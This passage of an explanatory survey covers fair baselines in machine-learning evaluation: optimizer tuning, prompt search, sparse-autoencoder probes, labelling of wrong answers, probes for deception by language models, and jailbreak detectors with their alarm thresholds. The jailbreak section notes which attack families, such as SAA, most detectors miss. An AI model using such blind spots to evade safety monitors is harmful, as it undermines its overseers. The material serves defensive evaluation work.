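The small lead at 1.2 billion parameters is less certain than the leads on smaller models. A full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute at that size, so the researchers predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW, but not for the other optimizers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that optimizers such as Muon, which adjust whole matrices of weights at once, need carefully scaled settings to keep their advantage over AdamW in larger models. Poor tuning can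 therefore make a new method look worse than it is, as well as better.

A new method has since kept a larger lead. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it. With 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. Hyperball also made tuning easier, because the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 across models of different widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 under weight decay. Some of its practical advantage could therefore come from needing less tuning, which is a real benefit to users. It also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose both sets of settings by hand.

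Equal tuning doesn't always favour the old method. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimizers on diffusion models, which generate text, molecules or images by repeatedly cleaning up corrupted data. The researchers gave each optimizer 100 tuning trials on two tasks and 50 on the other two, then retrained its best settings with three seeds.

| Task | AdamW | Best rival | Result |
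|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, bits per character | 1.815 | 1.807 | No clear difference |
| Molecules, perplexity | 2.072 | 2.066 | Rival better by 0.3% |
| News sentences, perplexity | 68.2 | 61.6 | Rival better by 10% |
| Faces, distance from real images | 6.88 | 6.32 | No clear difference |

Lower is better in every row. No optimizer was best on all four tasks. Soap, for example, came first on molecules but did worse than AdamW on news sentences. The large win on news sentences is provisional because training lasted only 3% as long as in earlier papers that trained diffusion models on the same data. These studies suggest that careful tuning of the baseline removes much of a typical claimed gain, though some new methods may keep their lead.

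### Probes and prompts

Unequal tuning can favour either a probe or a judge. For example, a developer might fit a probe to each of 32 layers with five seeds, then compare the best of these 160 versions with a judge that has one hand-written prompt. The gain from choosing the best seed is mostly luck, so most of it would disappear on a fresh test. Most of the gain from choosing the best layer would remain, because layers differ in quality. Luck would inflate the best score less than it would with 160 independent scores, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and every version is scored on the same validation answers.

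The opposite comparison sets a prompt found by a long search against a regression with default settings. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how such searches affect scores. They ran two kinds of automatic search, random search and a tool called DSPy, for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each search produced a shortlist of prompts, which the researchers scored on questions the search had not used.

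They report that choosing the best prompt on these new questions, and then reporting its score on the same questions, gives a result 1 to 3 points too high on average. But their reference value isn't the winning prompt's true accuracy. It is a weighted average over the shortlist, in which a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so it is close to a plain average. The excess therefore includes the real benefit of choosing a better prompt. Another of their methods chooses the winner on half the questions and scores it on the other half, which makes it possible to separate the two effects roughly:

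| Questions and search | Winner scored on the questions that chose it | Winner scored on other questions | Difference, mostly luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | 0.93 |

The first two columns of numbers are percentage points above the reference. Luck accounts for less than a point in every row. The difference slightly overstates the effect of luck, because choosing a prompt on half the questions finds a slightly worse one.

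A one-point gain from luck can still reverse a close result. After one DSPy search on mathematics, GLM-4's best prompt scored 25.7% on the questions used to select it, just ahead of the default prompt's 25.5%. Prompts selected the same way averaged 24.8% on other questions.

The gain from search can be much larger. The longest DSPy search raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics from 24.9% with the default prompt to 32.0%, measured on questions that weren't used to choose the winning prompt. A seven-point gain like that could make a judge beat an untuned probe, and using a fresh test set wouldn't reveal the problem. But search sometimes gains nothing, as with GLM-4, so researchers can't correct for unequal tuning by subtracting a standard number of points.

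### What should be equal?

Researchers who want to give two methods equal tuning have to decide what to measure. Each of the usual choices has a drawback:

| What both sides get | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The same number of trials | Methods differ in how many settings they have and how much each one matters |
| The same hours of computing | The result depends on the hardware and on how well someone wrote the code |
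| The same labels | One developer can try far more versions on those labels than another |
| The same human effort | Nobody can easily measure it, and earlier experience counts too |

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of matching methods by trials or by hours. The researchers tried 23 settings each for two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, on two small language models and two small image models. When both optimizers trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test error in all 20 paired runs, but it processed data less than half as fast as AdamW. When both had the same training time and the error was averaged over the whole run, Muon still won on images by about 20%, but AdamW won on language by 3% to 7%. The researchers used one graphics processor and a basic version of Muon, and faster code could reverse the language result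 again.

They also simulated developers who could try only some of the 23 settings. With one random setting, Muon's error was on average 13.7% higher than with its best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5% higher. With ten settings, these figures fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. When both get the same small number of trials, Muon therefore falls further short of its best result than AdamW does.

For probes and judges, the choice between equal trials and equal hours matters even more. Once a developer has stored the activations, fitting a linear probe might take a second, while testing a prompt on 500 answers takes 500 runs of a language model. If those runs take five minutes, an hour allows 12 prompts or 3,600 probes. Giving both methods the same number of trials would avoid this imbalance, but 12 probes that differ only in their seeds cover a much narrower range than 12 differently worded prompts.

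Giving both methods the same number of labels limits how much a long search can achieve. With 500 labelled answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. If the versions' true AUROCs also had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the errors were independent, only half of the winner's lead would be real. But a developer who tries 3,600 versions would still usually find a better one than a developer who tries 12.

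Human effort is the hardest to equalise. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience have narrowed the range of settings people try for popular methods, so a new method given the same number of trials starts at a disadvantage. They conclude there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair. Still, when budgets differ, a win for the less-tuned method is stronger evidence than a win for the other, because it won despite having less tuning.

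Limiting the number of settings also leaves a developer free to change the design. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave an AI agent 12 hours on eight graphics processors to improve published scientific models. When the agent had the same budget but could only tune settings, it gained a small fraction of what it gained without that restriction. On one benchmark, Mars-Bench, the unrestricted agent replaced the underlying network and gained about eleven times as much as it did from tuning alone. The creators of ten of the 20 published baselines had already tuned them, which left less for tuning to add.

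Using AI agents to tune the methods could make effort easier to equalise, because researchers can give the same agent the same instructions and time for each method. The agent's training may still have covered one method more than the other, just as a human developer may have more experience with one.

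## Is the rival method strong enough? The case of probing

A carefully tuned baseline can still be the wrong comparison. A baseline represents what a competent person would do without the new method, so it should be the best simple method available to someone with the same information. If a new detector uses every word of an answer and the baseline uses only the last word, the detector may do better only because the other words matter. Two studies from 2025, one of a new kind of probe and one of label-free detectors of wrong answers, measured how much such choices can change a result.

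### What a sparse autoencoder adds to a probe

An ordinary linear probe has thousands of weights, so many different probes fit the same twenty labelled examples perfectly, and some of them will fail on new examples.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used one with about 131,000 features, of which 114 were active on average. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, which is to minimise the average of

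$$\lVert h - (b + Dz)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

where h is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and D and b turn the features back into activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training needs a lot of text but no labels.

Many features respond to something a person can name. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, responds to mentions of living rooms. If a feature already matches the task, a few labels should be enough to find it. But the features don't capture everything in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected probes built on features to do worse when labels were plentiful, but hoped they would do better when labels were scarce or unreliable.

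Unlike ordinary probes, these probes also use features learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text. If they perform worse than an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, a shortage of data can't explain it.

### The toolkit test

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines, recognising basketball players by name and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activations at the last token. To build an autoencoder probe, they:

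1. converted the activations into features;
2. compared each feature's average value in the positive and negative training examples;
3. kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences;
4. fitted a logistic regression to those features.

The five baselines used the activations directly. They were logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings.

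The main test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures what a practitioner who already has the five baselines would gain from adding autoencoder probes. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the best validation score and gets that method's test score. The researchers calculate the result with and without the new probes. An invented example shows how a new method can do harm:

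| | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The practitioner gets 0.89 without the autoencoder probe, but picks the probe when it is available and gets 0.87. If the researchers had picked the winner by test score, adding a method could never have lowered the result, and even a useless method would have raised it whenever it won by luck.

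Choosing by validation score makes sense only when the validation data resemble the test data. They don't when the data are mislabelled or shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Toolkit | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight overall loss |
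| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | Toolkit | No average gain at any size |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Direct | No average gain at any level |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated, altered or harder texts | Direct | Often worse |

The few-label result is the most damaging, because scarce labels were the main reason to expect autoencoder probes to win. The researchers also chose methods and settings using only labels within the budget, which many label curves fail to do. With 13 to 128 examples, for instance, they used six-fold cross-validation. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the autoencoder probes. The practitioner therefore usually used an autoencoder probe at the smallest sizes,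 but gained nothing on average.

All the probes used layer 20, the best layer for the baselines, which favored the baselines. But the researchers chose which autoencoders to use, and how many features to keep, partly from average test scores, which favored the autoencoder probes. Neither choice seems likely to explain a failure in every condition. The researchers repeated everything except the shifted-data tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and the autoencoder probes again brought no overall gain.

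The living-room feature shows how a feature can fail on shifted data. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description suggested that it detected a concept, but it worked more like a detector of English words.

### How the early wins disappeared

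The two lead researchers wanted autoencoders to win and several times thought they had, as they describe in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. On some very noisy datasets, autoencoder probes appeared to be ahead, but only when the researchers compared the best test scores. They couldn't reliably pick the better method using validation scores, so the wins were probably luck.

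Another early win came from using the whole text. The first autoencoder probes read only the last token and beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. The researchers then took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the share rose to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built an ordinary probe that could use every token:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}$$

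Here v scores each token's activations, and q determines how much weight the token gets. Training fits both to the labels. With this probe among the baselines, the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. On a task about recognising places in Manhattan, the last-token probe scored 0.780 and the new probe 0.872, while no autoencoder probe scored above 0.805.

The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins on the 46 tasks in the published results, although the text mentions 60 tasks. The better baseline therefore removed about five wins, too few to estimate precisely how much of the apparent advantage was real.

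Treating both methods identically would not have solved the problem. An earlier study by Anthropic reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes after taking the highest value of each autoencoder feature and, for the rival method, of each raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the highest values of raw activations make a poor baseline. A single raw activation rarely has a meaning of its own, so its highest value gives little information about the text.

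The remaining episode involved flaws in datasets. One autoencoder feature revealed that, in a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when it was run over general text, a test suggested by Neel Nanda, a co-author. Until then, it had seemed that only an autoencoder could show the flaw.

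The autoencoder kept some advantages. It made such flaws quicker to find, because tools already exist for looking up what its features respond to. An ordinary probe might also miss a cue that is only the second or third most important. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote among three language models marked a quarter of the labels as wrong. On those sentences, a single autoencoder feature agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the ordinary probe did.

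### The case for autoencoders

One commenter on the blog post objected that even a perfect autoencoder could lose this test. If the model doesn't represent the concept clearly at layer 20, an ordinary probe can still combine thousands of weakly related activations, while an autoencoder probe can use at most 128 features. Another commenter accepted that using one layer for every task might favour ordinary probes, but doubted that the effect was large. Repeating the toolkit test with several layers would show how much the choice of layer matters.

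Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind answered part of the objection. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 examples that included new ways of disguising such requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features worked well on data like the training set but clearly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap.

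They also trained linear probes on the activations as reconstructed from all the features. Even without a limit on the number of features, these probes did significantly worse than ordinary probes on the new data. The autoencoders had apparently discarded useful information, so the limit on features can't be the whole explanation. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

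The best result in favour of autoencoders comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their autoencoder had 512,000 features, and the probes used each feature's highest value across the text. These probes generally beat ordinary last-token probes, except on sentiment when there were few labels.

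But Tillman and Mossing did not include an ordinary probe that learns how to weight all the tokens. Adding that baseline removed more than half of the wins in the earlier study. They did try taking the highest value of each raw activation, which made the ordinary probe worse. Their result shows that autoencoders can improve on the usual probe, but whether they improve on the best one remains untested.

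They also got a similar benefit with fewer resources, using what they call prompted probing. The developer adds a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, then trains an ordinary probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. This method needed the fewest labels overall and matched autoencoder probes when labels were plentiful. It requires another run of the model for each text, so autoencoder probes could still suit someone who lacks the compute for that.

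Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement in the literature to the baselines used. Another favourable study also compared autoencoder classifiers with last-token activations. The survey recommends that anyone with a known target start with a well-tuned supervised probe and the same number of labels, but cautions that the studies differ in too many ways for baselines to explain all of the disagreement.

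A different defence is that classification is the wrong test. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results for known concepts but recommends autoencoders for finding unknown ones, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs. A supervised probe can't do this, because nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has thought of. Autoencoder features helped Smith and colleagues find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless requests. They removed the differences before the main comparison, which helped the ordinary probes too. The defence is reasonable, but a claim about discovery needs its own baseline, such as a language model that reads the same texts and suggests what distinguishes them.

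### When word overlap decides which answers are right

Label-free detectors need labels for testing, and bad labels can make a weak detector look strong. Many studies of wrong answers have created labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. If the longest shared sequence has s words, the answer has L words and the reference has R, the score is

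$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2s}{L+R}$$

A common rule counts an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words counts as wrong, even if it is true. A detector could therefore do well just by flagging long answers.

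Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much this matters. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer questions from three datasets, then labelled each answer twice, once by word overlap and once by having GPT-4o mini judge its meaning. On real search queries, Mistral was right 7.8% of the time by word overlap and 39.0% according to the judge, so word overlap rejected at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted.

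These are the detectors' average AUROCs when the models saw no example answers:

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Length-adjusted answer probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
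| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

Eigenscore measures how much the activations vary across several sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions the activations occupy. When answers were labelled by word overlap, answer length was the best detector tested for both models. Eigenscore and eRank were both strongly correlated with length, so much of their apparent performance probably came from the labelling rule. Janiak and colleagues had proposed eRank as a detector themselves, and they report its drop in performance as a negative result.

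Their headline figure is a 45.9% drop for length-adjusted answer probability with Mistral on the search queries. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31% from the original value. The published figure is larger because it is the drop divided by the lower score. The detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Some scores rose. Semantic entropy, for example, went from 0.769 to 0.832 on trivia questions answered by Llama.

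The judge's labels are probably much better than the word-overlap labels, though the evidence is less clear than it first appears. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their verdicts scored 0.72 against the judge's labels and 0.14 against the word-overlap labels. According to the appendix, the sample consisted of answers on which the two sets of labels conflicted. That can't be quite right, because both sets had a recall of 95.7%, and if they had conflicted on every answer, the two recalls would have added up to 100%. A sample selected for disagreement also can't show how often either method is wrong on ordinary answers.

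With the judge's labels, length did about as well as several elaborate detectors. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers scored 0.713, ahead of Eigenscore at 0.694. But semantic entropy beat every length measure on average, for both models, with and without examples. Its lead over the best length measure ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Average length also takes more compute than it might seem to, because it requires sampling several answers.

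Janiak and colleagues tested only label-free detectors, but the same problem could affect supervised ones even more. A probe trained on word-overlap labels can learn to recognise long answers, which would raise its score on a test set labelled the same way. Part of its lead over a judge that tries to assess meaning would then come from the labelling rule. Reporting the score from answer length alone next to both would warn readers of the problem.

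### What each side owes the other

A paper that presents a supervised detector should also report the best score available without labels, so readers can tell whether collecting labels was worthwhile. For detecting wrong answers, the label-free baselines should include at least answer probability and a sensibly prompted judge. Tillman and Mossing included a prompted model and found that it was a strong baseline, but that probes could beat it with enough labels, especially at detecting wrong answers. They admit that they put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so they probably underestimate how many labels a probe needs to beat a prompted model.

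A paper on a zero-shot method should also report the score of a simple regression trained on whatever labels its developers used. If they chose the judge's prompt with 500 marked answers, they should also fit a logistic regression to those 500 answers, using a model's activations as inputs. Any open model that reads the answers can supply the activations, so this is possible even when the judge is available only as a service. If the regression scores higher, the labels would have been more useful for fitting a classifier than for choosing a prompt.

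Neither side should use the other's default settings and call that a baseline. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes for deception by language models. Developers train these probes on activations recorded after the model has been told to be honest or to be deceptive, and the wording of those instructions turned out to matter more than anything else. It explained 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 3%. Average AUROCs over ten test sets were:

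| Instructions used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default wording from an earlier paper | 0.689 |
| One wording chosen with 150 labelled validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best wording for each test set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A new detector that scored 0.71 would beat the default probe but lose to one with better instructions. The right baseline for someone with 150 labelled examples is 0.721. Requiring the detector to beat 0.797 would be unfair because that score relies on test labels and is partly due to luck. Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows which kind of deception to expect could get some of this gain in advance.

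### How many baselines are enough?

Researchers sometimes complain, with some justification, that critics can always ask for one more baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues, who had demanded better baselines, accept that further work on autoencoder probes might make those probes win, so their own critics could demand that work in turn. Each extra method also adds a chance of selecting one that did well on a small validation set by luck. The researchers point out that this could have hurt the autoencoder probes, since the toolkit included several versions of them, but a direct comparison of the best probe of each kind gave the same negative result.

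It is reasonable to demand a baseline when it uses the same information as the new method, takes little effort by comparison, and could plausibly explain the result. The probe that reads every token meets all three conditions. It needs no extra labels and takes far less compute than training an autoencoder, and reading more of the text was an obvious alternative explanation for the wins. Answer length also meets them, and computing it takes one line of code.

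Some baselines test a narrower claim. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes comparing probes on 20 selected features with two baselines: probes on the full activations, which show what the autoencoder loses, and probes on 20 randomly chosen active features, which show whether the selection matters. A paper that claims only to have found informative features needs the random baseline more than it needs another type of classifier.

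Authors can also narrow the claim instead of adding baselines. Only one rival is needed to test whether autoencoder probes beat last-token logistic regression on GPT-4o, but the claim that autoencoders improve monitoring requires many. A critic who wants the broader claim tested can run the missing baseline if the authors publish their data and activations. Some requested baselines are also unfair rivals. For example, a probe trained on 2,000 labels from the target task has information that a label-free detector lacks, so it can serve as a ceiling, but losing to it doesn't mean the detector failed.

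## Reference examples and alarm thresholds in jailbreak detection

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreak detectors compare each new prompt with stored, labeled prompts, and most need a set of harmless prompts to choose the score above which they raise an alarm. Both uses rely on labels that aren't included in a count of training examples. The prompts a developer chooses for these purposes can determine which detector looks better.

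### What each kind of detector needs

| Detector | Basis for the score | Labelled prompts behind the score | Access to the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Patterns in the text of marked prompts | Often thousands | None |
| Probe | Activations of marked prompts | Often hundreds or thousands | Activations |
| Reference-based detector | Comparison with stored prompts | Varies, 1,600 in the main example below | Activations or gradients |
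| Text-improbability filter | How improbable the wording is | None | Token probabilities, which another model can supply |
| Policy reader | A written policy | None for a new policy | None |

Gradients measure how small changes to a model's weights would affect the probability of a given reply.

The text-improbability filter uses the fewest labels, but it is weak against fluent attacks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), which tested 28 kinds of hand-written jailbreak, suggests that such filters can rate harmless prompts as more suspicious than these jailbreaks, because the harmless prompts are often the less probable text.

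Reference-based detectors are the hardest to classify. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that needs "zero jailbreak training data", and for fairness compares it mainly with other detectors that need none. The claim about training data is correct as worded, because the harmful prompts MTK stores are plain requests that don't try to get around a model's safety training. But the released version stores 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, so its label budget is at least 1,600.

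A detector can also do without a separate classifier and still use many labels. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, group labelled prompts, store the centre of each group, and classify a new prompt by whether the nearest centre is harmful or harmless. Their method used 66% to 75% fewer labels than a classifier built on the same text encoder, and its AUROC was at most 0.017 lower. When they transferred both detectors to new datasets, theirs was 1.6 points more accurate on average. It still used between 1,488 and 15,846 labels per dataset to adapt the encoder, build the groups and choose settings. The reduction also depends on whether the classifier needed all its extra labels, which a plot of its performance against the number of labels would show.

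### From a score to an alarm

*Beyond AUROC*, by Mohammad Tehabsim and colleagues at the University at Albany, separates the two roles of stored prompts. Let R be the reference set, C the calibration set of harmless prompts, and s(x; R) the score of a prompt x. For a probe, R is the training set. If the operator accepts false alarms on a share α of harmless prompts, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha(R,C) = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\big)$$

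where Q is a quantile, here the value that a share 1 − α of the calibration scores do not exceed. The detector raises an alarm when s(x; R) is above τ. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, ten of them score above the threshold. With a 1% budget only two do, so a couple of odd prompts in the calibration set can move the threshold a long way.

Changing C moves the threshold but not the scores. Changing R changes the scores of new and calibration prompts, so it can alter both the ranking and the threshold.

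MTK shows how R enters a score. At each layer of the model, it sorts the stored prompts by their distance from the new one and calculates the average position of the k nearest harmless prompts:

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here m_j is the number of harmful prompts nearer than the j-th harmless one. If the four nearest prompts are harmless, harmful, harmless and harmless, and k is 3, the values of m are 0, 1 and 1, and r is 2.67. An outlier detector fitted to harmless prompts then flags any prompt with an unusual sequence of r values across the layers.

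An alarm therefore means that a prompt is unusual, not necessarily that it is close to harmful prompts. On three of the four models tested, prompts from the SAA attack family had fewer harmful neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did.

### Two detectors with the same 1,600 labels

Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on exactly the 1,600 prompts that MTK stores, and chose the probe's layer by cross-validation within that set. The usual objection that one method had more labels therefore doesn't apply. They also tested GradSafe, which compares gradients with those of stored safe and unsafe prompts; HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a direction linked to refusals; and a filter that flags improbable text. The detectors protected four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. They set the alarm thresholds using about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of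 real users' messages to a chatbot.

The table gives the average share of attacks caught across twelve families:

| Model | False-alarm budget | Probe | MTK | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | Improbability filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 7.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3 | 1% | 41.6% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 16.0% |
| Mistral | 1% | 28.6% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 0.8% | 12.3% |
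| Vicuna | 1% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama-2 | 5% | 70.5% | 57.0% | 69.7% | 48.8% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | 5% | 68.3% | 74.2% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 23.3% |
| Mistral | 5% | 50.6% | 60.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 5% | 40.3% | 55.4% | 41.0% | 52.9% | 12.1% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught the most attacks on three models, and MTK caught the most on Vicuna. At 5%, MTK was ahead on three models, and the probe was ahead only on Llama-2, by less than a point. AUROC would have been a poor guide to performance at the 1% rate. On Llama-3, MTK had the higher AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) but caught fewer than half as many attacks as the probe at that rate.

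Some of MTK's leads are also less certain than they look, because the detectors had different false-alarm rates under the same limit. On Vicuna at the 1% setting, MTK raised false alarms on 2.0% of the 500 harmless test prompts and the probe on 1.2%. On Mistral at the 5% setting, the rates were 4.8% and 2.8%. A lower threshold for the probe would have narrowed MTK's lead in both cases by an unknown amount.

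MTK also benefited from its random seeds. The seed released for each model ranked first out of about fifty by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. Seeds picked without looking at results would rank this high less than once in a million tries, though the researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers picked them. The seed also determines which attack prompts enter the test, so a favourable seed can make the test easier as well as improve the detector.

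Tehabsim and colleagues state that their table is not a ranking of detectors. They used their own port of GradSafe on three of the four models and an adaptation of HiddenDetect, so a low score for either may be due to the implementation rather than the method. This concern doesn't apply to the probe or to MTK, which the researchers ran from its released code, but the results don't support a single ranking of those two either, because their order depends on the model and the false-alarm budget.

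The averages also don't show which attacks a detector misses almost entirely. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 combinations of model and internal detector caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one attack family, even though their AUROC on that family was at least 0.85. The improbability filter had an average AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Yet on three models it caught every SAA prompt at 1% false alarms, while the other four detectors caught practically none. An operator could reasonably run it alongside a probe despite its low average AUROC.

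### When the harmless prompts change

The results above used thresholds set on real users' prompts. Researchers sometimes use tidier data, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested four older detectors with thresholds set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds this way, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate on ToxicChat was 12% to 27% for MTK and 12% to 20% for the probe, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

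MTK had a higher false-alarm rate when calibrated on Dolly prompts than on an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause. The rate was higher partly because Dolly also supplies 300 of the stored harmless prompts. New Dolly prompts resemble these and get low scores, which lowers the threshold.

For an operator with 100,000 harmless prompts a day, a false-alarm rate of 27% instead of 5% means 22,000 extra false alarms. Setting the threshold on real prompts mostly corrects the false-alarm rate, but it lowered the probe's average detection rate from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. A paper that used Dolly for both calibration and testing could therefore report the higher detection rates alongside a 5% false-alarm rate, a combination no operator would get in practice.

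Small differences in the threshold can matter just as much. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% of SAA prompts at one that flagged 7.6%. In a test with 500 harmless prompts, the two thresholds differ by 11 false alarms.

A similar overlap may make one of MTK's published results look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 2% on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about a fictional character's criminal record. Those test prompts came from the OR-Bench benchmark, and the released version of MTK stores 200 OR-Bench prompts as harmless examples, so the 2% is an in-distribution result.

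### Swapping the stored examples

When a new attack appears, the operator of a reference-based detector can store examples of it without training a new classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this approach by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful prompts with prompts that resembled SAA but were not in the test set. They did this for three reference sets, refitting the outlier detector and resetting the threshold to 5% each time, and averaged the results.

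| Model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

As a control, they replaced the same 200 entries with ordinary harmful prompts. This left SAA detection on Llama-3 and Vicuna almost unchanged, so the gains on those models came from the SAA examples. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of the other families about as much as the SAA examples did, so that loss probably has another cause. On Mistral, swapping in the SAA examples worsened every result, including SAA detection.

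Even an arbitrary redraw of the reference set can change the result. With the test prompts held fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across redraws. The researchers caution that redrawing the reference set did not consistently cause more variation than changing the test prompts. They also found three stray pieces of formatting among the stored harmful prompts for Llama-2. Reference sets that contained more of these ranked SAA prompts better, so part of that ability came from errors in the data.

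### Leaving out attack types and sources

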